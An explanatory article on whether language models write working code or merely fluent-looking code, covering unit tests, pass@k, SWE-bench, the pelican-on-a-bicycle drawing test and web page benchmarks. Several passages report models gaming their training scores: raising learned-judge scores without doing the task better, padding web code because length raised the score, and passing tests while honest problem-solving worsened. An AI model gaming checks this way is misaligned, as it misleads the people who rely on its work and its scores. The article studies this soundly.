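# Are language models getting better at writing code, or only at writing code that looks good?

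## What is the difference between better code and better-looking code?

A language model is a program that generates text, including the source code of software, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Language models now write a large share of new code, as Kadam notes in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of 628 studies on improving the quality of that code. Some of this code produces pictures, games and web pages, which look more accomplished with each model release. People who use and test the models disagree about how much of the improvement is in what the code does and how much is in how it looks.

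*Fluent-looking output* is code or a picture that looks like good work, whether or not it does what the user asked. *Working code* does what the user asked when a computer runs it, including in cases the request did not spell out. A program is often both, but someone who reads code without running it, or glances at a web page without clicking on anything, learns mostly how good it looks.

### A line of code that reads well and is wrong

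The median of a list of numbers is the middle one once the list stands in order. If the list has an even count of numbers, the median is the average of the two in the middle. Suppose a user wants a median function in the programming language Python, and a model offers this:

`sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]`

Here `sorted(xs)` puts the numbers in order, `len(xs)` counts them, `//2` halves the count and drops any remainder, and the square brackets pick out the number at that position, counting from zero. For the list [1, 2, 3], the count is 3, halving it gives 1, and position 1 holds 2, which is the median. For [1, 2, 3, 4], the count is 4, halving it gives 2, and position 2 holds 3, but the median is 2.5, as the documentation for the Python library simplestatistics shows for the same list. The line looks correct because it is short and uses the language the way experienced programmers do, and many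 of them would miss the fault.

Programmers catch such faults with unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code and check that it gives the expected result. The faulty line would pass a test that only checks [1, 2, 3]. The teaching site Invent with Python has an exercise on finding the median, with a fuller set of checks: an empty list should give Python's "no value", [1, 2, 3] should give 2, a list of ten numbers should give 5.5, and a list of nine should give 6. A loop then shuffles the nine numbers a thousand times and checks that the answer is still 6 each time.

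The faulty line passes 1,002 of these 1,004 checks. It fails on the ten numbers, where it returns 6, and on the empty list, where it stops with an error. The thousand shuffles don't reveal the fault because it appears only in lists of even length, and every shuffle has nine numbers. Tests reveal a fault like this only if at least one covers the case that the code's writer overlooked, so a function can pass 99.8% of its checks and still be wrong for a large part of its possible inputs.

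### The standards that code can meet

The median line meets the least demanding standard, which is to look right. It has sensible names, a tidy layout and familiar patterns. It also runs without an error on any list that isn't empty. Passing tests is a harder standard, and how much harder depends on who wrote the tests.

The next standard after passing tests is the judgement of the maintainer, the person responsible for a software project who decides what goes into it. Programmers submit a proposed change as a *pull request*, which the maintainer accepts ("merges") or sends back. A change is *mergeable* if the maintainer would accept it as it stands. The maintainer considers whether the change is correct, whether it fits the rest of the project, and whether the next person will be able to understand and alter it. The last standard is whether the code does its job in use, with real users and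 with inputs that nobody wrote down in advance.

Code can pass its tests and still do poorly on other qualities. Kadam takes several of these from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality: maintainability (how easily people can read and modify the code), efficiency (how much time and memory it needs) and security. In one set of experiments that Kadam cites, researchers broke into about half of the server programs that had passed all their functional tests. In an older set, correct answers from GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, took on average about three times as long to run as solutions written by people.

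Code can meet one of these standards and fail another. Ugly code can do its job for years. A maintainer may turn down a correct change because it repeats something the project already has, and a script that someone runs once and deletes needs no maintainer. With a *visual artefact*, something seen on a screen that a model makes by writing code, appearance is part of the job and sometimes all of it. A drawing in SVG, a text format that describes a picture as shapes with numerical coordinates, mainly has to look like its subject, so enthusiasts who ask each new model for a pelican on a bicycle can judge the results by eye. A web page's layout is also there to be seen, but its buttons have to work too.

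### How a model learns to write code

Developers first train a model to predict each next piece of an enormous amount of existing text, including code. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent language to imitate. Errors in things that follow consistent rules, such as spelling and matching parentheses, disappear once the model is large enough, but errors in arbitrary facts that rarely appear in the text persist. OpenAI wrote this about factual statements, but code has a similar split, because brackets must be closed in every file, while whether a function has to handle an even-length list depends on what the function is for.

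Learning to predict code teaches a model more than appearance. Much of what makes code work is regular too, and to predict the next line of a real program well, a model has to reflect some of what the earlier lines compute. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) provides fairly direct evidence for this. It describes Codex, a model trained to predict 159 gigabytes of Python files from public software projects, with no reward for correct answers. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3, the general-purpose model its design was based on, solved none.

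The next stage, reinforcement learning, does use rewards. The model writes many answers, a procedure scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal automatic version for code, which runs a set of tests on the model's program and returns 1.0 if they pass and 0.0 if they fail or take longer than three seconds. This score ignores the code's appearance, but it rewards correctness only as far as the tests check it. If the only test of a median function were [1, 2, 3], the faulty line would score 1.0 and training would make it more common. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found this problem in practice, with wrong fixes that had passed their tests among the examples used to train one publicly available coding model.

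The other source of scores is opinion. People compare answers and say which they prefer, developers train a second model to predict such preferences, or they use a *model judge*, a language model that scores another model's output. Opinion can account for qualities that tests don't cover, such as readability, but it can also favor answers that merely make a good impression. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo and colleagues describe a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They scored its answers to programming problems by running them against prepared test cases. They did not use learned scoring models for reasoning tasks because, in large-scale training, they had seen models find ways to raise such scores without doing the task better. According to the updated text of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek did use learned preferences at a later stage,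 for general helpfulness.

Developers commonly mix these methods, so that a single model has training for function and for style. When OpenAI launched its programming product Codex (a reuse of the 2021 name), it wrote in *Introducing Codex* (2025) that it had trained the underlying model to match human style and preferences about pull requests, and also to keep running tests until they pass. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, lays out the whole course for one model:

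- The model first predicts text that includes about 600 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) of complete software projects.
- It then learns from selected example answers. A judging model compares candidates in pairs against a checklist that covers accuracy, usefulness and conversational style, and the team credits this step with more consistent style and clearer, more professional prose.
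- Example web pages go through two filters. One model inspects screenshots for layout and visual quality, and then an automated browser clicks buttons and fills in forms to see whether the page responds properly.
- Reinforcement learning scored by unit tests comes on top. Models write many of those tests, and the team keeps the ones on which the largest number of independently written solutions agree.

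The last step saves a great deal of human labour, but a mistake that most of the solutions share could survive the vote.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a later paper by the same team, treats each of these scores as a stand-in for what the user wants. Tests check only a small part of that, and model judges check more but are easier to fool. When the team scored web pages from their source code and screenshots, the model learned to write longer and longer styling and scripting code because length raised the score. This did not happen with a judge that operated the page in a browser. Human raters without a detailed checklist tended to prefer impressive-looking pages that did not work properly. In some runs, the share of tests passed stayed high or rose while honest problem-solving got worse.

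Knowing how developers trained a model therefore doesn't reveal which side of its output improved. Someone has to run the code.

### Scoring code by running it

Until about 2021, researchers mostly scored a model's code by how closely its text resembled a *reference solution*, the known human-written answer. Chen and colleagues objected that a huge number of different programs do the same thing. They also found that wrong programs from their model often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did, so the usual score partly measured whether code looked right.

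Their replacement was HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Each HumanEval problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and its answer counts if it passes the problem's unit tests, of which there are 7.7 on average. A model's *pass rate* is the share of tasks on which its code passes all the required tests.

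Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, Chen and colleagues reported the pass rate for a stated number of attempts. Their measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it for a problem, generate n answers, count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k answers, drawn at random from the n, all come from the n−c failures, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the chance of at least one success. Averaging over the problems gives the benchmark score.

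If 3 of a model's 10 answers to a problem are correct, the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 30%, for k = 1. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five answers contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Chen and colleagues showed that the more obvious calculation, 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 83%, is biased. They used 200 answers per problem to reduce the variance of the estimate. The model is the same in both cases, but a reader who sees "92%" without the value of k will think it is much better.

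Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred, but a user who receives a hundred answers still has to find one that works. In the same work, a version of Codex with additional training solved 37.7% of the problems with a single answer. When the researchers generated a hundred answers and picked the one to which the model assigned the highest probability, it solved 44.5%. When they used the unit tests to pick, it solved 77.5%. How natural a program's text is therefore gives some evidence of whether it works, but much less than running it does.

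HumanEval is now mostly of historical interest. Kadam describes it as close to its ceiling for the strongest models and probably affected by *contamination*, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's problems by hand to guard against this, because public code already contained solutions to well-known problems, including more than ten public collections of answers to a single contest site, Codeforces. Publishing a benchmark weakens that protection, since later training data may include it. A memorised answer still runs and passes the tests, but it is little evidence that the model can solve a new problem.

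The tasks have grown as well. Much of the present debate concerns *coding agents*, which Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, describe as language models equipped with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. An agent works through many steps inside an existing project and ends with a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. Benchmarks for agents often start from pull requests that a project has already merged. In SWE-bench Verified, a leading example that Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, the agent gets the project as it stood before the change, along with the original report of the problem. The task counts as "resolved" if the agent's patch passes tests that failed because of the bug and doesn't break a selection of tests that passed before. Shayanfar and colleagues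 caution that "resolved" does not establish that a maintainer would accept the patch, or that the tests cover everything that matters.

### The rival claims

One view is that the gains are real. Reinforcement learning has rewarded models for passing many tests, and because tests run the code, its appearance does not help it pass. Some evidence beyond pass rates also supports this view. Kadam found that, across thirteen current models, maintainability and security improved as general capability rose, although efficiency did not.

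Sceptics reply that the models have mostly got better at producing code that looks good or at doing well on benchmarks. Developers select for outputs that please raters, and they tune their models on tasks much like those in the benchmarks. These practices would make code look better and raise scores without improving the underlying skill by much. Shayanfar and colleagues cite research that fits this suspicion, in which the gains from tuning a model on one coding benchmark carried over to others only to a limited extent.

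Many observers think the gains are real but smaller than the scores suggest. Brand and Denain regard SWE-bench Verified as one of the best public tests of coding agents, but they say its scores may be too high because a patch can pass every supplied test and still introduce a new bug.

Testers can distinguish better code from code that only looks better by changing the test conditions. They can set tasks too new or too private to have been in the training data, check the code with hidden tests that neither the model nor its developers have seen, or have experts review it.

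| Claim | Unfamiliar tasks | Hidden tests | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gains are real | Newer models lead older ones by about as much as on familiar tasks | Few passes turn into failures | Experts accept a share of the work that rises in step with scores |
| They are mostly appearance or training to the test | The lead of newer models nearly vanishes | Many passes turn into failures, and the problem grows with each release | Acceptance stays flat while scores climb |
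| They are real but smaller than scores suggest | The lead shrinks but remains | Some passes turn into failures, and newer models stay ahead | Acceptance rises more slowly than scores |

All of these predictions concern change between models, so a single low result cannot decide among them. Suppose an older model solves 50% of familiar tasks and 30% of new ones, and its successor solves 90% and 60%. The successor gained 40 points on familiar tasks and 30 on new ones, so three quarters of the improvement carried over to new tasks, even though the gap between familiar and new tasks grew from 20 points to 30. New tasks may also be harder, which is another reason to give the same ones to both models.

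Hidden tests and expert reviews can both be wrong. A hidden test can fail working code because it checks for a detail that wasn't in the request. An expert may reject a correct change over its style, or approve a wrong one that reads well, like the median line. A rejection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the reasons for the rejections, and an approval means more if the reviewer ran the code.

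## What does the pelican-on-a-bicycle drawing test show?

An *informal test* is a prompt that people give to each new model and judge by eye, without a scoring rule. The best-known one comes from Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models and who has asked nearly every notable model since October 2024 to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". Castillo (2026) notes in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* that Willison's results are often among the most upvoted comments in discussions of new releases on the forum Hacker News. The drawings have improved a great deal since 2024. It is harder to tell whether the rest of the models' code improved along with them, and Willison has changed his mind about it.

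### Drawing by coordinates

The models in this test produce text, so they shouldn't be able to draw at all, as Willison put it in his talk *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*. But they can write code, and an SVG file is code. It gives each shape a position as two numbers, the distance from the left edge and the distance down from the top. A back wheel and the rear part of a bicycle frame might look like this:

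```
<circle cx="80" cy="150" r="40" fill="none" stroke="black"/>
<path d="M 80 150 L 140 150 L 120 90 Z" fill="none" stroke="black"/>
```

The first line draws a circle of radius 40 with its centre at (80,150). The second moves an imaginary pen to (80,150), draws lines to the pedals at (140,150) and the seat at (120,90), and closes the triangle. The frame meets the wheel only because both lines contain the same pair of numbers. If the second line started at (95,150), the file would still be valid, a browser would display it without an error, and the code would look just as tidy. But the frame would stop short of the axle, and anyone who looked at the picture would see that the bicycle was broken.

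A full drawing has dozens of these dependencies. The front fork has to end at the front axle, and the feet have to reach the pedals. If the model moves a wheel, it has to move everything that touches the wheel. The order of the shapes also matters, because a browser paints them in the order the file lists them, each on top of the last. To put one leg on each side of the frame, the model has to write the far leg first, then the frame, then the near leg. A model that writes the whole bicycle and then the whole bird puts both legs in front of the frame.

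Willison posts the models' code on the code-sharing site GitHub under the name simonw. In one file from October 2025 (simonw, 2025), the "main frame" runs from (200,350) up to (300,300), across to (400,300) and down to (450,350), forming an open arch. A real bicycle frame consists of closed triangles, so the remaining tubes have to meet those points exactly.

The model usually does all this without seeing the picture. It can first work out coordinates in a long text, which developers call reasoning. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used 13,241 tokens of reasoning to produce a drawing of 3,417 tokens, as Willison reported in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (2026).

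In *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle*, Glaser had models turn their SVG into an image, inspect it and revise the code. Willison (2025), in *Trying out Gemini 3 Pro with audio transcription*, quotes Glaser as finding that most of them adjusted details but kept the composition of their first attempt. Willison had run a similar experiment a few months earlier and was surprised by how little it helped. In a follow-up to *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle*, Glaser called Google's Gemini 3 Pro the clear winner. By the model's own account, it improved the frame in its second version and the neck in its fifth, then added motion lines in its sixth, some of them wrong.

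There is some evidence that models connect SVG code with the thing it depicts. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar looked inside one of Anthropic's models for features, patterns of internal activity that go with a particular concept. The same feature became active for eyes in a face made of typed characters, in SVG code and in prose. Its activity also depended on the surrounding shapes, according to the passage quoted by Willison (2025). The researchers asked readers to treat the result like something a colleague mentions at a lab meeting. Even if the result holds up, recognising an eye in code is easier than placing the parts of a bicycle so that they meet.

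### From the unicorn to the pelican

Microsoft researchers tried something similar before Willison. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck and colleagues asked an early version of GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in scientific documents. They asked three times over about a month, while OpenAI was still refining the model, and the unicorns became more sophisticated. To check that the model had not memorised a unicorn, they removed the horn from the code and asked the model to put it back, so it had to work out which shapes formed the head.

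Willison (2024), in *Pelicans on a bicycle*, said he chose the subject because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that nobody had published an SVG of a pelican on a bicycle that a model could have learned from. He later added that most people can't draw a bicycle from memory, because they forget how the triangles fit together, and that a pelican is the wrong shape to ride one.

Willison ran the prompt through 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The drawing from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had two circles joined by a triangle for a bicycle. The bird was a grey oval with a circle for a head, a beak like a yellow banana and two dangling legs. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew one bicycle on top of another to accommodate the pelican's shape. As late as November 2025, Willison's *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*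 (2025) called even the best models' results "laughably awful" and said few models had drawn a bicycle of the right shape.

A year later most of the leading models could do it. The entries for November 2026 on Willison's archive page, *163 posts tagged "pelican-riding-a-bicycle"*, include these:

- OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, drew layered feathers, a hooked bill and a trailing red scarf. One wing holds the handlebars, and the feet are on the correct sides of the frame.
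- Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 drew a good frame and correctly placed legs, with a pouch slightly out of line with the beak. At its highest setting it produced no picture, because it used up 128,000 tokens on reasoning.
- Google's Gemini 4 Carbon drew a pelican in a sailor hat, with a fish in the bicycle's basket. Willison called the bicycle "funky but workable".
- GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Z.ai, drew a recognisable pelican on a bicycle that didn't look as if it could steer.

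The remaining faults are mostly in the structure and rarely in the hats and gradients. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro put both legs on the same side of the frame, Meta's Muse Wonder left out one bar, and Mistral Large 4 put both pedals in front.

### Drawing quality and usefulness

Willison started the test as a joke about how hard it is to compare models. To his surprise, for about the first year the models that drew better pelicans also tended to be more useful. This was his impression from dozens of releases, and he did not quantify it. For the June 2025 talk, he ranked the pelicans systematically by having a cheap OpenAI model pick the better drawing in each of 500 pairs, then turning its choices into chess-style ratings, all for 18 cents. The ratings ranked the drawings but did not measure whether the better ones came from more useful models.

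A link of this kind is plausible even if drawing a pelican has no special connection to writing software, because larger and better-trained models were improving at most things at once, including keeping numbers consistent over a long file. But the link lasts only as long as drawing and the other skills improve together.

The pelican test failed, in Willison's view, on 16 April 2026, when Alibaba and Anthropic released models on the same day. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, Willison (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with a compressed Qwen model, a file of about 21 GB that ran on his own computer. Qwen's bicycle frame had the correct shape. Opus got the frame wrong, and made a different mistake with it when he raised the model's reasoning to the maximum.

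Willison very much doubted that the compressed model was more powerful or useful than Anthropic's latest release, so he concluded that the quality of a model's pelican no longer tracked its usefulness even loosely. The post doesn't measure usefulness separately, so the argument relies on his prior opinion of the two models, though few programmers would dispute that opinion. Willison also judged the pelican from a different Qwen model "outstanding" for a model of only 16.8 GB, so Qwen's result was not a lone fluke. By May, he was telling the audience of his talk *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026) that the test had exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark.

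In July he wrote that the connection had been "mostly severed". GLM-5.2 drew better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, but he did not think it was as capable overall. Coding agents spend most of their time using tools over long sessions, and he considered the test's biggest limitation to be that it does not involve doing this reliably.

Comparisons within one family of models have held up better. In *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*, Willison (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with three GPT-5.6 models at every reasoning level. He thought all of Astra's drawings, including the cheapest at under ten cents, looked better than GPT-5.6 Sol's best, although below the highest setting Astra still did not reliably put the legs on both sides of the frame. Mistral's models show the same pattern. Mistral Large 3 drew what he called a "terrible" pelican and scored 9 on the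 general index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The model's successor drew a good one and scored 38.

How much the model reasons also affects the result. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Google's cheap model, drew a plain bird on a flat green strip for 4 cents. At the next reasoning setting up, it used six times as many tokens, cost 24 cents, and produced a seaside scene that Willison found competitive with the larger Gemini 4 Neon. A comparison between two models is therefore partly a comparison of settings and budgets, and two people who run the same prompt on the same models at different settings can disagree about which draws better.

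### Would anyone notice training for the prompt?

The prompt is now famous, and a pelican on a bicycle has appeared in Google's and OpenAI's launch presentations, so readers often suspect that laboratories train their models to draw one. Willison's main reply, in November 2025, was that they would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it for other creatures on other vehicles and see whether those drawings were much worse. He also argued that any such training was clearly not working well, since the drawings were still so bad. He cited a denial by Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who wrote that "we do not hill climb on svg art", meaning that the company does not repeatedly adjust its models to raise their scores on it.

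As the drawings have improved, they have become weaker evidence that laboratories don't train on this test. Spot checks with other animals and vehicles would still expose a laboratory that trained only on pelicans riding bicycles, but a moderately careful one would train on many animals and vehicles, and its model would pass.

Google has at least shown an interest in drawings of this kind. In February 2026 its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, posted a video of animated drawings from Gemini 3.1 Pro that included a pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car and a dachshund driving a stretch limousine. Willison says Google is the only lab where he knows staff have worked specifically on SVG.

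Drawings of pelicans on bicycles can also get into the training data without anyone intending it. Willison's original reason for choosing the subject no longer holds, because he has published a large collection of such drawings. He doubts that they help, since a model that learned from them would draw odd pelicans. Steve Cosman, another programmer, has been deliberately adding bad examples. Willison (2026), in *scosman/pelicans_riding_bicycles*, praises Cosman's collection, in which "Pelican Riding a Bicycle #1" is a bear on a snowboard. Contamination of coding benchmarks is different because the answers in the training data are usually correct.

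### Castillo's 1,008 drawings

Dylan Castillo tested the suspicion in July 2026, for about $80. He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat), which gave 48 prompts worded almost exactly like Willison's. Seven models each drew every combination three times, producing 1,008 drawings. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.7-Max. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated each drawing from 1 to 5 on the animal, the vehicle and whether the scene made sense, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

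If a lab had trained its model for the prompt, the model should draw pelicans, bicycles or the two together better than their difficulty would suggest. Castillo first looked through the pictures himself and saw no sign of this. In the ratings, pelicans came sixth of the eight animals and bicycles fifth of the six vehicles. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations.

A low rank does not settle much, because a pelican on a bicycle may simply be harder to draw than a cat on a skateboard. Castillo therefore fitted a regression, an equation that splits each score into parts:

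score = model's general level + difficulty of the combination + model's extra on pelicans + model's extra on bicycles + model's extra on the exact pair

Suppose the average model scores 3.8 on pelicans riding bicycles, and one model scores 0.2 above average on everything. It should get 4.0 on them. If it gets 4.5, the remaining 0.5 is unexplained, and the last three terms divide it up. A model that does well on pelicans whatever they ride gets a pelican extra, while one that does well only on the famous pair gets the last term. The results for the seven models were as follows:

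| Extra measured | Results, in points | Statistical strength |
|---|---|---|
| Pelicans, on all six vehicles | −0.11 to +0.14 | None close to significant (smallest p = 0.25) |
| Bicycles, with all eight animals | −0.18 (Grok 4.5) to +0.27 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | Only Gemini below 0.05 (p = 0.022) |
| The exact pair | Largest +0.35 (GLM-5.2) | None significant (p = 0.12 for GLM-5.2) |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the model had no real advantage. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Seven models and three extras make 21 tests, so chance alone should produce about one "significant" result. Gemini's bicycles were the only one. A standard correction for 21 tests lowers the threshold to about 0.002, and Gemini's p-value is well above that.

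Castillo also checked whether the pelican on a bicycle looked memorised. In the Hacker News discussion of Kimi K3, a commenter called OtherShrezzing had pointed out that the models' pelicans share a style that the prompt doesn't ask for, and Willison agreed that they tend to ride red bicycles from left to right. All 21 pelicans on bicycles in Castillo's set faced right, and no other combination faced the same way every time. But 81% of all the bicycle pictures faced right, as did 78% of all the pelicans and 20 of the 21 pelicans on scooters. Other commenters noted that people usually photograph a bicycle from the side with the chain, which would explain why the bicycles face right. The scenery didn't stand out either, since other combinations also had recurring details. Every flamingo on a boat had a sun in the picture, and 38% of the otters on planes wore scarves, even though labs haven't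 been accused of training for that combination.

One of Castillo's side results bears more directly on the difference between code that looks right and code that works. By mid-2026, the models nearly always produced valid SVG but still often drew the bicycle incorrectly. He had to ask again for a usable SVG only 11 times, but the judge found a missing or disconnected part, such as a pedal or a frame that didn't reach the axle, in two thirds of the bicycles.

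Willison (2026) called the experiment excellent and far more diligent than his own spot checks. It is good evidence that these seven models were not crudely trained for the prompt, but weaker evidence against subtler kinds of training.

First, the estimates are imprecise. Castillo gives an average margin of error of about ±0.6 points, which is noticeable on a scale from 1 to 5, so the test could easily miss a smaller boost. Some margins must be narrower, because Gemini's +0.27 on bicycles was statistically significant. The margins are probably widest for the exact pelican-bicycle pair, the one people suspect, because each model contributed only three drawings of it.

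All the scores also come from one judge model. Castillo did not test whether it would give the same drawing the same rating twice, and he did little to check its ratings against human opinion. The judge belongs to the same family as GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models tested. But a bias toward one model's style would raise that model's scores on all 48 combinations, and the analysis compares each model's pelicans with its own otters and whales. Random errors by the judge are a bigger worry because they would make a real boost harder to find.

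More drawings would not reveal whether all the laboratories had trained on pelicans on bicycles, because the regression measures each model's extra against the average model. If all seven had done so to the same degree, the higher scores would look as if the combination were easy, and every extra would come out near zero. The only evidence against this is the raw ranking, where the pair came 42nd. If it ranked that low even after a large shared boost, it must have been nearly impossible to begin with, which seems unlikely, but there could have been a small boost.

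### Training for drawing in general

Castillo thinks it more likely that laboratories train on SVG as a whole, or on a broad category such as animals on vehicles. His experiment cannot detect this, because a model trained that way would improve on all 48 combinations, just as a generally more capable model would.

OtherShrezzing suspected that a data company sells the labs a private set of well-made drawings of animals on vehicles. Willison replied that if such a product existed, someone would have told him by now. Another commenter did not see why it would matter, since the resulting model would still be surprisingly good at drawing. That commenter had also tried insects playing sports and fruit practising martial arts, which nobody would train for specifically, and found that models had improved on those too.

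That commenter has a point, at least about whether the drawings are really better. A model that can draw a subject it has never seen has learned something, however it was trained. Training for the single prompt would produce little beyond one good picture, while training on drawings in general produces a skill people can use to make icons and illustrations.

The pelican test interested people because it seemed to indicate how good a model was at everything else. Once a model has been trained specifically on drawings, the test no longer indicates that, even if the model has really learned to draw. If a model has practised SVG, its drawings give a programmer very little evidence that it can repair a database. Willison's Qwen result is what we would expect if some laboratories had trained their models on drawing more than others, though differences in luck could produce the same result.

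The skill is also less general than the best pelicans suggest. The Cool S is a doodle popular with schoolchildren, made by connecting two rows of three short vertical lines with a few strokes. Diffbot's *opus cant draw the cool s* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 struggled to draw it from a description in ordinary words but succeeded when the instructions contained explicit coordinates. This is one company's anecdote, but it suggests the same difficulty as the bicycle frames, which is working out where the parts of a familiar shape go.

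### What one drawing can show

Some critics say they have already found models that draw the pelican well but fail at similar drawings. Willison had said he would love to find a model that draws a great pelican on a bicycle and a terrible sloth on a skateboard. Topfi, another commenter on Hacker News, asked for the sloth from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that had beaten Opus 4.7 in April. The result was barely recognisable as anything, and Opus 4.7 did far better. Topfi reported a similar failure by Grok 4 Fast, which drew a consistent pelican but could not draw a mushroom in a rowboat. Topfi couldn't say whether the laboratories had trained for the pelican deliberately or had merely failed to remove it from their training data.

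Castillo's results do not answer this, because neither model was among the seven he tested. Willison had named the sloth himself, so Topfi did not go looking for a combination that would fail. But on the day of the original comparison, Willison had also checked the result with one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo on a unicycle, and again preferred Qwen's drawing. Later, a sceptic who suspected that GLM-5.1 had received special training suggested an opossum on an electric scooter, and the model produced an animated opossum much better than those from the other models Willison tried.

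The same Qwen model wins with a flamingo and loses badly with a sloth, but each result is based on only one or two drawings. That is too few to tell whether the model has a real weakness outside popular subjects or just varies a lot from one attempt to the next.

A single pair of drawings is weak evidence of which model is better. Suppose one model draws a sound bicycle 70% of the time and another 50% of the time. With one drawing each, the better model comes out ahead in 35% of comparisons, behind in 15%, and tied in the other half. With three drawings each, it comes out ahead in 54% but still behind in 17%. Someone who honestly posts one comparison after every release will therefore publish a fair number that rank the worse model higher. The scored drawing benchmarks use many prompts partly for this reason.

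A single drawing is more useful as a record of particular faults. In February 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Elon Musk's review of a pelican drawn by one of Anthropic's Opus models. Musk complained that nothing connected the pedals to the rear wheel, that both legs were on the right side of the bicycle and that the handlebars were disconnected. Anyone can check those complaints against the picture, and they remain true of it whatever the model draws next. Likewise, a good drawing proves that the model can produce one but doesn't show how often it does.

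But people who judge by eye also consider things other than faults of that kind. Qwen's winning flamingo wore sunglasses and a bow tie and seemed to be smoking a cigarette. Willison noted that the spokes of its unicycle were too long, but said it had "a lot of charisma". He gave it the win partly for a code comment, not visible in the picture, that pointed out the sunglasses. He called the flamingo from Opus competent and slightly dull, though a judge who looked only at the unicycles might well have chosen it.

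## Do measured tests of drawings, web pages and interfaces show the same gains?

Willison judged his pelicans a few at a time, and Castillo's 1,008 drawings came from models of a single season, so neither measured progress. Several research benchmarks apply one scoring rule to hundreds of drawings, web pages or interfaces. Some score only how the result looks, while others also test it in use, and the two kinds produce very different results.

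### What a screenshot hides

A web page contains instructions for what to display and for what should happen when someone clicks. Here are two versions of a button:

```
<button onclick="addToBasket()">Buy</button>
<button>Buy</button>
```

A browser draws the two buttons identically. Clicking the upper one runs code called addToBasket, if the page has it, while clicking the lower one does nothing. An online shop whose buttons all do nothing could therefore match its designer's picture perfectly.

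The simplest way to score a web page is to render it and compare the image with a target, either pixel by pixel or with a model such as CLIP, which converts images and captions into lists of numbers that are close together when the contents are similar. This comparison can miss faults in how the page works. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey that covers code for websites, notes that relying on rendered images is easy to do at scale but biases the field toward correct appearance. In *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026), the top models scored 0.71 to 0.79 for visual similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, but their pages passed only 23% to 52% of the interactive tasks. *MV-Bench* (2026) describes dashboard charts that looked correct but showed the wrong column of data or made-up values.

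Image similarity is also a poor guide to drawings. In *SVG-Score*, Cipriano, Zini and colleagues (2026) changed one detail in the caption of each of 200 SVG drawings, such as a colour, a number or a position, so that the caption no longer fitted. The CLIP score should have fallen, but it barely moved for wrong numbers and positions, so a bicycle drawn with three wheels would probably score about as well as one with two. The score moved slightly more for wrong colours, and dropped sharply only when the researchers replaced the whole drawing with plain circles or a blank background.

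Another approach is to have a model judge the picture against a checklist, with items such as whether the search box is at the top or the wheels touch the ground. Judges detect more than CLIP does, but they are weak on geometry and layout, where drawings of bicycles usually fail. *SVGEval* (2026) found that the major models were consistently poor at assessing both. Cipriano and colleagues tested a judge in the same way as CLIP, and it reacted to wrong numbers and positions in colour drawings, but much less in black-and-white ones. A judge that sees only still images cannot tell the two buttons apart.

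To test whether a page works, a person or a program has to click on it. HTMLBench-400, one of the benchmarks used in *WebWorld* (2026), has 400 requests for web pages and 6,000 scripted tests that click, type and resize the window, then check what happened. *WebWorld* reports the share of tests passed beside the total score so that readers don't mistake a visual gain for a functional one. Scripts are less reliable when two working sites arrange the same feature differently. *Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an agent that reads a written instruction and finds the right button itself. The agent can also be wrong. It agreed with human checkers on 218 of 250 results.

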